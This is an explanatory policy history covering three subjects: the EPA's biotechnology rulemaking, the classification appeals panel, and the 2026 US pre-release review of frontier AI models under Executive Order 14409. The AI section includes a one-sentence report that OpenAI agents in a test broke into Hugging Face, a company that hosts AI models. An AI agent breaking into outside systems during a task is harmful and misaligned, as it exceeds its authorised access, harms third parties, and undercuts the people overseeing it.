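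The EPA's legal argument seems stronger, since requiring notice only for risky microbes would make companies judge the risk before the review began. The committee's worry about cost was also legitimate, because even a routine notice can delay a small company's field test until the next growing season. The two sides could have compromised by exempting types of microbe that had proved harmless, as the EPA's later drafts did. In 1988, though, the committee had little reason to compromise, because OMB would not release the draft without wider support.

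The committee relied on OMB's power to stop the EPA. It could not have ordered the EPA to withdraw any part of the draft, but OMB could hold all of it. In February 1989 the head of the EPA withdrew the draft and asked the public for comments, hoping to find more support there, but the comments were mixed.

The committee then tried to settle the question itself. In mid-1989 its chairman set up a working group under an assistant secretary of agriculture, and in November the group submitted a paper with four options. The full committee could not agree on any of them. The chairman passed the paper to the White House science office, which sent it on to the Council on Competitiveness, a group of senior officials under Vice President Dan Quayle whose aims included reducing regulatory burden.

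By then the committee had few defenders. Mervis's *Critics Rip U.S. Biotechnology Panel* reported accusations that it had encroached on other agencies' authority and hidden its work from the public. In December 1989 the Administrative Conference (ACUS) recommended that the committee concentrate on gathering facts and sharing information, open its meetings, and leave uniform policy to OMB. GAO dates the committee's end to about the same month. In January 1990 Quayle set up a biotechnology working group within his council, and the EPA had to deal with that group instead.

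### Seven more years

The new group had the Vice President's backing, but it also struggled to settle on a definition. In July 1990 the White House published principles that covered any organism with "deliberately modified hereditary traits", with possible exemptions for safe categories. The EPA rewrote its rule to match and finished a draft in December 1991. Two months later the White House issued final principles that dropped this definition and told agencies to act only where the risk was unreasonable. The White House did not explain how the EPA should apply this standard to a law about new substances.

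GAO's *Biotechnology Regulation* (1992) reports that the Council on Competitiveness refused GAO's request for interviews and documents, so the public account of the dispute is fuller on the EPA's side. The refusal also made the council, which had taken over the dispute, harder for Congress to examine than the committee, which had at least held some public meetings.

President Clinton took office in 1993, and in September 1994 the EPA published a proposed rule that returned to the 1986 intergeneric definition. The EPA's *Microbial Products of Biotechnology; Final Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1997) followed on 11 April 1997, almost nine years after the first draft went to OMB. It requires companies to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new microbe commercially, and sets shorter procedures for some well-understood microbes. For outdoor experiments, researchers can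 instead file a shorter application, which the EPA aims to review in 60 days, but they must wait for approval even if the EPA misses that deadline.

Throughout the long delay, the EPA kept using the definition that the committee had objected to. Under the 1986 policy, companies therefore still had to give notice of intergeneric microbes. But the EPA had no binding rule for research, and the industry was uncertain about what would come next.

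### Did the framework succeed?

Companies did get products through the system. By May 1988 the EPA had received 16 notices for biotechnology products under the Toxic Substances Control Act, 12 for outdoor tests. It had allowed seven to go ahead with restrictions and had refused none, according to Hoffmann. One of the products was a bacterium meant to help alfalfa take up nitrogen, which Biotechnica International began testing in a Wisconsin county that summer.

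In 1991 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found that the United States led the world in biotechnology, according to Eisner's *Report Cites Threats To U.S. Leadership In Biotechnology*. Case studies from the early 2000s by two White House offices, the Council on Environmental Quality and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), found no significant environmental harm from any government-approved product. These findings are reasonable evidence that existing laws were enough to let an industry grow without a disaster. They are weaker evidence for the framework itself, because OTA credited strong basic research and companies' ability to turn it into products, and OSTP, which helped write the case studies, had also published the framework.

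Industry associations told GAO in the early 1990s that the missing rule made it harder to plan and to raise money for research. They had an interest in saying so, and GAO did not measure the lost investment. Some critics thought the eventual rule was worse than none. *Why Government Is the Problem (and What to Do about It)*, a hostile account of the EPA, argues that its policies singled out gene-spliced microbes against scientific advice and favoured large companies that could afford the paperwork. It also criticizes the industry for never pushing hard for anything better, and reports that a trade association's representative said at the committee's public meeting in 1986 that what companies really needed from government was more databases.

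The gaps remain, though the dispute has ended. The EPA can require notice only of work with a commercial purpose, and the NIH guidelines bind only institutions that take federal research money. A privately funded experimenter with no commercial aim could release a microbe without falling under either, unless the microbe was a plant pest or a pesticide.

In July 2015 the White House told the three agencies to update the framework. The White House's *Improving Transparency and Ensuring Continued Safety in Biotechnology* said the system protected health and the environment, but acknowledged that the public could find it hard to understand. The update, completed in January 2017, explained which agency did what and did not change the statutes. In 2022 President Biden ordered the agencies to look for remaining gaps and ambiguities. In December 2024 a federal court struck down the Department of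 Agriculture's 2020 rule, which had exempted some gene-edited plants from review, and the department had to return to its older regulations.

The EPA still uses the committee's test. In September 2025, its *TSCA Biotechnology Regulations* page defined intergeneric microbes as those formed from organisms in different genera. The definition now also includes microbes formed with synthetic DNA from outside their own genus. A company that edits a bacterium's own genes can still make a microbe that the EPA does not consider new.

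## The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, 1995 to 2026

When someone asks the US government to release a secret document, the agency that classified it usually decides whether to release it. Its officials have good reasons to refuse, because they will be blamed if the release does harm and the contents may embarrass them.

In April 1995, President Bill Clinton signed Executive Order 12958, which gave people a way to challenge these refusals by creating the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). The panel's six members can overrule an agency by majority vote. An agency head who objects can appeal to the President, but without an appeal, the panel's decision stands. Once the panel has voted to release a document, the agency cannot prevent the release by stalling, whereas in the biotechnology dispute, the EPA's rule stayed on hold for as long as other agencies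 objected.

### Six members acting for the President

Presidents have set most of the rules on government secrecy by executive order since Franklin Roosevelt issued the first in 1940 (Kosar, *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, 2009). Officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how badly its release could damage national security.

Clinton's order had six officials each appoint a senior official to the panel: the secretaries of State and Defense, the Attorney General, the Archivist of the United States, the President's national security adviser and the Director of Central Intelligence, who then ran the CIA. The President picks one of the six members as chair. The panel first met in May 1996, according to its official web page, *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel*. The Director of National Intelligence now appoints the intelligence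 member, and the CIA can send a temporary member to vote on its own documents.

The panel has no staff of its own and relies on the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a part of the National Archives that supervises the whole classification system. According to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), its staff check whether an appeal qualifies, write to the agency and the requester, prepare the documents for discussion, host monthly meetings and draw up the ballots. Relying on one member, the National Archives, for staff probably helps requesters, because the Archives exists partly to let people read old records.

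Clinton could give the panel this much authority without a statute. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the President's power to control national security information comes mainly from his role as Commander in Chief. He can therefore let other officials use it on his behalf. The panel formally only advises and assists him, but if no agency head appeals, its vote counts as his own decision. This delegation works because the classified documents already belong to the government he runs.

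Much of the panel's influence comes from the rule that the agency, rather than the panel, must appeal to the President. If the panel votes to release a forty-year-old cable, an agency head who wants to keep it secret must persuade the White House that it deserves the President's time, and then explain why officials from several other departments were wrong. Few old cables are worth that much trouble. If the panel had to make the appeal instead, its members would face the same problem, and the agency would keep most of its secrets without having to defend them.

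Clinton applied a similar default to old records in general. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years, even if nobody has reviewed them, unless the agency claims an exemption. The panel can reject or shorten an exemption, and the agency can again appeal only to the President. This gives the panel some influence over whole categories of records, although most of its public work concerns individual documents.

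### From request to release

Anyone can start the process by asking an agency to review a particular document, described well enough for staff to find it with reasonable effort. ISOO's *Appeal Procedures for the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel* (2026) sets out the timetable. The agency has a year to make its first decision. If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency, which has another 180 days to answer. After a final refusal, or if the agency misses either deadline, the requester can go to the panel.

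The panel's staff have 30 days to notify the agency, which then has 60 days to hand over the material or explain why it can't. The members discuss the document and vote to release all of it, release part of it or keep it secret. If they vote for release and no appeal to the President succeeds, the staff publish the declassified text on the National Archives website.

Erik Larson, a researcher, used this process to obtain a memorandum of the 9/11 Commission's joint interview with President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney, held in the Oval Office in April 2004. The memorandum quoted both men at length but was not a full transcript. It remained secret after the commission published its report and closed.

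Larson's appeal over the memorandum became case 2012-163, where 2012 is the fiscal year. The panel released the 31-page document on 9 November 2022, according to *9/11 Commission Interview with President George W. Bush* on The Black Vault, a website that collects government records. By then Bush had been out of office for almost fourteen years. Without a lawsuit, Larson got a document about a former President's own conduct that its custodians had refused to release, but he had to wait about ten years after reaching the panel.

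### How often the panel overrules agencies

In fiscal 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals covering 33 documents. ISOO reported that this was a typical number of appeals for recent years.

| Outcome, fiscal 2024 | Documents | Share of documents | Pages | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declassified in full | 20 | 61% | 140 | 32% |
| Declassified in part | 6 | 18% | 258 | 59% |
| Kept secret in full | 7 | 21% | 38 | 9% |

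The panel released all or part of 26 of the 33 documents. It released most of the longest ones only in part, and a partial release can omit anything from a few names to all but a few sentences. The documents released in full included a set from 1961 on American involvement in Laos, all of which had previously been secret.

The panel has also reversed agencies often over a much longer period. *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists' secrecy project, reports that the panel has overturned a large majority of the classification decisions it has considered on public appeals. This has made the process an attractive alternative to the Freedom of Information Act, under which a requester can sue but judges usually defer to intelligence agencies on what would be dangerous to reveal. The panel's members have security clearances and work with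 secrets themselves, so they can tell an agency that it is exaggerating the danger more easily than judges can.

These reversal rates do not measure how often agencies classify things wrongly. A core group of researchers and historians files most of the appeals, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History*, and such experienced requesters are likely to pick documents they have a good chance of winning. Requesters can also ask only for documents they know enough about to describe. The long wait helps them too, since a document that was dangerous when the agency first refused it may be harmless ten years later. The agency might have released some of these documents anyway if someone had asked again.

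The panel does not release everything that reaches it. In November 2024 it declassified a CIA analysis of the military government that took over South Vietnam in 1963, but it kept all of a 1989 cable from the national security adviser Brent Scowcroft Top Secret, according to ISOO's *ISCAP Releases from November 2024* (2025). In 2026 it twice upheld the CIA's refusal to say whether certain records existed. It also kept a 1963 telegram secret because it contained information about human intelligence, according to ISOO's *ISCAP Appeals 2015-053, 2012-132, & 2013-026*.

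### The CIA's claim to the last word

The CIA objected to the panel's authority almost from the start. In March 1999 George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, challenged its right to review his refusal to release three documents. He accepted that the panel could review most of his classification decisions. But he argued that when he decided a document would reveal intelligence sources or methods, the panel could check only whether he had made that decision, not whether he was right.

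Tenet relied on the National Security Act of 1947, which made the Director responsible for protecting sources and methods from "unauthorized disclosure". Clinton had specified that nothing in his order would override the act. Tenet also argued that most of the agencies on the panel had no working experience of intelligence, and that the President would have to hear an appeal every time the panel overruled the Director.

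The head of ISOO and the general counsel of the National Archives disagreed with Tenet, and the dispute went to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Moss (1999), in *ISCAP Jurisdiction Over Classification Decisions by the Director of Central Intelligence*, rejected every part of Tenet's claim. Clinton had opened "all" classified information to review and listed two exceptions, for the White House's own papers and for certain CIA operational files. If he had also wanted to exempt everything about sources and methods, he would presumably have listed it too.

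Moss went further on the 1947 act, which told the Director to prevent unauthorized disclosures. He reasoned that a disclosure the President has approved is authorized, and so is a release the panel orders, because the panel acts for the President. He also thought that a law letting the Director keep a secret the President wanted to publish would probably conflict with the Constitution.

Moss said less about expertise. He wrote that the President could take advice from whichever departments he liked, and Clinton had chosen the ones on the panel. That settles the legal question but does not answer Tenet's practical worry, because a State Department official may well fail to see how an ordinary-looking sentence could expose an informant. The facts did not support Tenet's concern about the burden on the President. The dispute arose almost four years after Clinton signed the order, and it concerned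 only three documents. Moss added that a President who found the appeals too burdensome could change the policy.

*Justice Dept Rebuffed CIA Secrecy Claims in 1999* (2001), an article in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter Secrecy News, called Tenet's claim "audacious" when the opinion became public in January 2001. Moss had rejected the CIA's legal argument but had also pointed out how the agency could still get what it wanted.

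### A veto from 2003 to 2009

On 25 March 2003, President George W. Bush issued Executive Order 13292 (*Further Amendment to Executive Order 12958*, 2003), which allowed the Director of Central Intelligence to object when the panel decided to declassify information that the Director owned or controlled. To object, the Director had to determine that releasing the information could damage national security and would reveal a human source or the use of an intelligence source or method. The information then stayed classified unless the President overruled the Director on appeal.

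Bush left the panel's members and voting rule in place and kept the final decision for himself, but he reversed the default outcome for the documents the CIA cared about most. If Tenet had lost a vote before 2003, he would have had to persuade the President to keep the document secret, whereas under the new rule anyone who wanted it released would have to persuade the President to overrule his objection. The grounds for an objection were broad, because many CIA documents reveal something about how the agency collects intelligence. Other members also had less reason to spend time on a CIA document if they expected the Director to block its release.

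A CIA veto had some merit. An agency can later release a document it wrongly withheld, but it cannot take back an informant's name once a foreign government has read it. Foreign intelligence services may also share less if they think the panel could release their secrets. These are strong reasons for the panel to consider the CIA's objections carefully and keep some documents classified, but weaker reasons for a veto, since the Director already had a representative on the panel and could appeal to the President if the panel made a dangerous mistake.

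President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13526 on 29 December 2009, replacing the CIA's veto with a temporary vote on its own documents. The CIA's representative can try to persuade the other members that a release would be dangerous, and the agency can still appeal to the President.

Some releases from the following years suggest that this made a difference. In fiscal 2012 ISCAP listed decisions on a series of President's Daily Briefs, the intelligence summaries prepared each day for the President, from 1967 to 1969. The case numbers date the appeals to 2004 and 2005, when the Director still had his veto, and the panel decided them after he lost it. But the panel might have released the briefs at about the same time under the old rule, since it takes years to decide most cases and the briefs were more than forty years old by then.

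### A queue of 1,200 cases

The panel's backlog can now keep a document secret for a very long time without a CIA veto. About 1,200 appeals were waiting in fiscal 2024. That year the panel received 34 new appeals and decided 14, and its staff closed another 44 because they did not qualify or the requester had withdrawn. At 14 decisions a year, the panel would need more than eighty years to decide the appeals already waiting.

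More than half of these cases reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). This is a serious gap in Clinton's design. An agency loses if it ignores a vote of the panel, but if it ignores the original request, the document stays secret while the appeal waits in the queue, and the agency avoids the work of reviewing it. An official who wants to delay a release would do best never to answer, although many of the missed deadlines are probably due more to a shortage of reviewers than to strategy.

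Agencies can take years even when they do answer. In May 2021, The Black Vault asked the CIA for a fresh review of its 1963 interrogation manual. The CIA gave its first decision in February 2024, almost two years later than the rules allow, and released little that was new. The site appealed within the agency the next month and got an answer in July 2026, more than two years later, although the limit is 180 days.

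The newly released passages included an estimate that as many as seventy percent of Soviet defectors in some years after 1955 had been controlled agents. The CIA had kept that number secret for six decades. The Black Vault could have appealed to the panel as soon as the first deadline passed in 2022, but its appeal would have competed with hundreds of older cases.

Shortages of money and staff are part of the problem. ISOO's employees also inspect agencies, oversee the handling of sensitive unclassified information, and support several other committees. The panel's December 2023 letterhead listed William Fischer as both the National Archives' member and the executive secretary, because he was also ISOO's acting director (ISCAP, 2023). Michael Thomas, a later director, told President Trump in 2025 that the secrecy system could not be modernised without investment in people and equipment.

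The panel also has little control over what agencies initially classify. Agencies classify new documents every day using written guides, and ISOO found problems in eight of the nine guides it examined in fiscal 2024. Some guides did not give a reason for secrecy or a date for ending it. By the time the panel corrects a mistake in one old document, the agency may have repeated it in thousands of newer ones.

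### Reforms and releases in 2026

Obama's order still governed the panel in August 2026, when Thomas issued new procedures under it. Agencies now have to treat the panel's decisions as precedents and update their classification guides to match. The panel's staff will ask agencies to confirm that they have, and ISOO's inspectors can check the guides during their visits. The panel will also look for appeals that could settle many similar cases at once. If agencies comply, the new procedures could reduce the backlog more than a modest increase in the number of votes would, because one decision about an old type of weapon or report could open every document that describes it.

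Thomas also dealt with the cases that agencies had never answered. The panel can now vote to send them back with a new deadline of one more year for a first decision or 180 days for an internal appeal. These cases stay on the panel's list, and its staff will track them. This returns the work to the agencies that avoided it, but it gives them extra time after they have already missed one deadline, and Thomas set no penalty for missing the next. A tougher rule would have treated an agency's silence as consent to release, as happens with the panel's own decisions, though it might have released dangerous information that nobody had read.

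The panel published several long-delayed decisions that summer. On 31 August it released 38 documents from the files of Louis Nichols, an assistant to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, in a case that dated from fiscal 2008. On 11 September, the 25th anniversary of the 2001 attacks, it released a summary of President's Daily Briefs that the 9/11 Commission had compiled, in an appeal that dated only from fiscal 2022.

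The newer case had powerful supporters. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) describes the board's almost two decades of lobbying for these records. The President and congressional leaders appoint the members of this advisory group, which wrote to Trump about the records in June 2026. Larson, by contrast, had waited ten years for a document about the same attacks.

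The CIA published several dozen daily briefs of its own on the same anniversary. Its director, John Ratcliffe, called this "an act of exceptional transparency" and the agency's largest single release of such briefs, according to the Associated Press's *CIA releases dozens of presidential daily briefs on bin Laden and al-Qaida* (2026). The panel had for years been declassifying briefs from the 1960s, which made it harder to argue that a daily brief must always stay secret. But the CIA had other reasons to release its briefs, since the board was pressing the White House and the anniversary was approaching, and it could choose which ones to publish.

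## The US review of frontier AI models under Executive Order 14409, 2026

In June 2026 President Trump told three departments to design a process for reviewing the most capable AI models before release. The models belonged to private companies, unlike the documents that the classification appeals panel votes on, which the government already owns. Trump gave no official a new power to hold a model back. Still, by the end of the month, Anthropic had switched off two models because of a letter from the Commerce Department, and OpenAI had limited a launch at officials' request.

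### Testing by agreement

The government had been testing frontier models since 2024. That year the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute signed public agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let its staff evaluate their models before and after release. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not issue licenses. In November 2024 the institute formed the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. These members knew more than the institute about nuclear weapons, hacking and disease, but the taskforce could not make a company hand over or change a model.

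The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and kept the agreements in place. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, describes how the Commerce Department expanded them on 5 May 2026. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their terms to fit the administration's AI policy. The department also named CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on models not yet public.

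All of this was voluntary for developers. They let CAISI test their models because they found the tests useful or wanted good relations with the government, and they could presumably have stopped if CAISI became a nuisance.

### Mythos and the cancelled signing

At the end of March 2026, Fortune revealed that Anthropic was developing a powerful family of models called Mythos. On 7 April, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as a step change in cyber capabilities, and about a week later it said it would not release the model to the public, according to a history by the law firm Paul Weiss. It instead gave the model to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences before such tools spread, according to the CBS News article *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

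A model that finds an old flaw in a bank's software helps whoever gets the model first, the bank or a thief. Anthropic had decided who would get its model first, and officials saw that the next company might choose less carefully. Trump had begun his term promising to free AI developers from government constraints. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that fifteen months later his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the strongest new models.

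The first version of Trump's order would have given the government access to these models for 90 days. The White House invited technology executives to the Oval Office for a signing in May, then cancelled it a few hours before. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," Trump told reporters, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Tillipman writes that calls from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and from other technology leaders reportedly caused the cancellation. The loudest objection was that reviews would slow American companies in their race with China. A narrower objection was that a voluntary review could become a licensing system that nobody had voted for.

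Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version that cut the 90 days to 30 and included a clause stating that it did not create a licence. The shorter period was a concession to developers, whose rivals release new models every few months, so a company that waited three months could lose its lead. But a month is a short time to study a system whose abilities may surprise its own makers. CFIUS has 45 days for just its first review of a purchase.

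### What Section 3 lets officials do

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), describes the review. Trump gave officials 60 days to set it up and divided the work as follows.

| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and a voluntary framework for developers | The Treasury; the Secretary of War, through the National Security Agency (NSA); Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA | The White House Chief of Staff, through the National Cyber Director; the President's science adviser; Commerce, through NIST |
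| Determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director; the science adviser; the director of CISA; other War Department officials as appropriate |

"Secretary of War" is the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, so it knows what skilled hackers can do. Trump made its director responsible for "such a determination" in the sentence after the one about setting a threshold. On a narrow reading, the director only decides where the threshold lies. Tillipman reads the sentence as also covering the designation of individual models, which is probably right because Trump gave that job to nobody else.

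The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not reach the threshold.

Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government's access period comes before those partners receive the model, so the public launch may be later still.

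Trump added that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that he could not lawfully have created one without a statute, and he cited none. The Supreme Court set this limit in the steel seizure case of 1952. But the clause covers only Section 3, and in Section 5 Trump preserved every power that departments already had by law, including powers that could keep a model off the market.

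Trump's order leaves out most of what a body like CFIUS uses to settle disputes. It has no chair or voting rule for the three departments, and no procedure for taking a disagreement to the President. It also does not specify what should happen if testers find a serious danger on the twenty-ninth day. The default therefore favours the developer, which can release its model if officials disagree or run out of time.

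### From Commerce to the NSA

Before June, CAISI was the government's main tester and worked mostly in the open. Under the order, the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only advises on the design of the benchmark and the framework. The NSA director does not have to consult the department about the threshold.

CAISI kept its agreements with the companies. The NSA received a new and more important job, designating covered models, which no one had done before and which CAISI might have expected to get. Tillipman thinks the choice was a mistake. She accepts that the NSA is best placed to judge the threat, but she doubts that it should run a standard that may determine which products sell. CAISI had the access and the experience, though she concedes that it lacked money and a statute of its own.

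A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. Testing continued internally. If the report is accurate, CAISI lost a way to influence companies. It cannot order a company to fix a model, but a company that expects a government report to describe its model's failings has a reason to correct them before publication.

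### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest models. Mythos 5 was the stronger model, and Fable 5 was the version open to the public. Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either one. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

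The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter lets the department act without writing a rule for the whole industry. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick relied on an existing export regulation and on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He did not need the executive order or the consent of the departments designing the review.

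American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. The company disabled both models for all its customers to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter to Anthropic but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Reuters, which had also seen the letter, reported that he pointed to possible use of the models by military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia (Kim, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, 2026). The two accounts are compatible if he named the kind of danger that the law covers without describing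 any evidence about these models. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass protections, but said the letter contained no specifics.

Lutnick signed the letter, his department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it, and a US official confirmed to reporters that Commerce had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). So Commerce, which has only an advisory role in the new review, was the first to keep a model from the public, using a power that Congress had given it for another purpose.

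The department began to relax the restriction within weeks. It first authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which calls the controls unprecedented. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 30 June that it no longer needed a licence for either model. The restriction had lasted 18 days. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to customers on 1 July as part of an agreement, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The company and the administration had been negotiating over the controls since at least mid-June.

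This comes close to the borrowed power that Team Telecom used when it attached security terms to FCC licences. It worked within hours, much faster than any interagency review could have. But Lutnick's tool did not fit the problem well. He could restrict foreigners' access, but doing so also cut off American hospitals and banks that might have used the models to find their own weaknesses. Other developers also learned that a letter could arrive at any time, but not what would prompt one.

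### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch its GPT-5.6 models. On 26 June it announced that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that at the government's request it would begin with a preview for a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the models to everyone that day.

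These facts come from OpenAI and Altman, as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It is less clear who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with officials. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the government had vetted them, and PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the administration would decide who got access at first. OpenAI kept control of its launch if officials could only look at the list, but if they could remove names, they were deciding who could use a commercial product.

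On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. The delay had lasted 12 days, well short of the 30 that Trump's order allows. But officials had asked OpenAI to hold back public release while trusted partners used the model, and the order has no provision for such a request or for clearing the release afterwards. Section 3 lets officials examine a model before trusted partners get it and then help choose those partners. The framework also did not yet exist.

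The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, is certain that OpenAI had Anthropic's experience in mind. That is likely, since Lutnick's licence requirement was still in force when OpenAI made its announcement. But within days of the order's signing, OpenAI had also promised to give the government early access to its covered models, and Altman had written that the order "gets the balance right". Since OpenAI had already chosen to cooperate, it might have accepted a short delay without any threat.

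### What the government can demand as a customer

Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) listed federal purchasing, export controls and voluntary testing as the building blocks of the administration's policy. Tillipman thinks purchasing could have the most lasting effect. She asks why companies welcomed an order that could not compel them. One reason is that they would help write its terms, and another is that taking part in a voluntary review gives them a good argument against a compulsory one. But the main developers also sell to the government and want to sell more.

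The developers had seen that a dispute with the government, which was also their customer, could hurt their business. After a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department earlier in 2026, the government declared the company a supply chain risk and told agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic had to sue to get a court to temporarily block both measures.

Suppose an agency wants to buy an AI system to guard its network. Its contracting officers cannot test a frontier model for dangerous hacking skills, and none of them wants to be blamed for choosing a model that leads to a major breach. They can give a higher score to a bidder whose model has been through the government's review. No law requires the other bidders to take part, but they may lose the contract if they don't. A few years later, the agency may consider only bidders who have taken part, which would make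 the voluntary review mandatory in practice for companies that want to sell to it.

The pressure can also reach developers with no federal contracts. A cloud company that sells to an agency may have to promise that its suppliers meet the same terms, and will then require the same of the developer whose model it uses. The Energy Department has already written the principles of Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI" into a contract clause that binds subcontractors at every level. In a national security memorandum issued within days of the June order, the administration told defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with firms that repeatedly act against its AI policies.

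Tillipman's best precedent is FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud computing. It began as guidance from the White House budget office and quickly became a practical requirement for anyone selling cloud services to agencies. Congress later put it into law. Such requirements can also change products sold outside government. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, and suppliers found it cheaper to make one accessible product for everybody than a separate one for the government.

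These cases make her prediction plausible, but in June it was still a prediction about what agencies could do. The comparison with FedRAMP is also imperfect, because cloud companies could read the security baseline they had to meet, whereas an AI developer may have to satisfy a classified threshold. This worries her because a losing bidder can challenge how the agency scored the bids but will find it hard to challenge a benchmark it cannot see.

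### The unpublished framework

In early July the Financial Times reported that the government was negotiating voluntary release standards with developers (Stan, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. On 3 August a White House official said that the administration had finished the framework by its deadline, but would not say what was in it. Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process, not the framework. The official told Axios that calling something unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

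The next day officials showed the document to companies at the White House. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as attendees, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft. Attendees could not photograph or scan the document, so companies have since had to work partly from memory. This detail, like almost everything else outsiders know about the contents, comes from unnamed sources.

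In August those sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026, the first of two reports with that heading) that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their employees' access and log everyone who used it. Several officials would take part in the review, and no single office would run it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

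Officials learn more about what the public will get when they test a nearly finished model, but they have less room to ask for changes, because by then the company has usually built its launch plans around the model.

The reported exclusion of open models is harder to defend on grounds of safety. A developer releases an open model by publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work, and anyone can then copy them. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so review before release matters more for open models. The text of Trump's order makes no exception for them. Mitchell wrote that the framework exempted them for the time being, but that officials had told the companies they were considering including open models.

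The exception may be a practical one, since many of the strongest open models come from China, whose developers have no reason to submit to an American review. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Reviewing only American open models might send users to Chinese ones.

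In July, OpenAI agents in a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which made a different kind of gap obvious. Axios' second *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the framework had no process for companies to tell the public about incidents that models cause before release. Sources also said they still did not know how to approach the government or who would examine their models. One complained that the definition of a covered model amounted to telling developers they would know one when they were building it.

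At least one company has confirmed that it used the process. Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted Astra, its most powerful model, and called the review "productive". But neither the companies nor the government have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman's remark therefore shows that OpenAI cooperated, but not whether the reviewers found anything or asked for changes.

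### Is it licensing?

Critics with very different politics have concluded that the review is, in effect, a licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress calls it licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's policy and also uses the phrase "de facto". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects to the secrecy because the public cannot rely on a rulebook that only the companies have seen.

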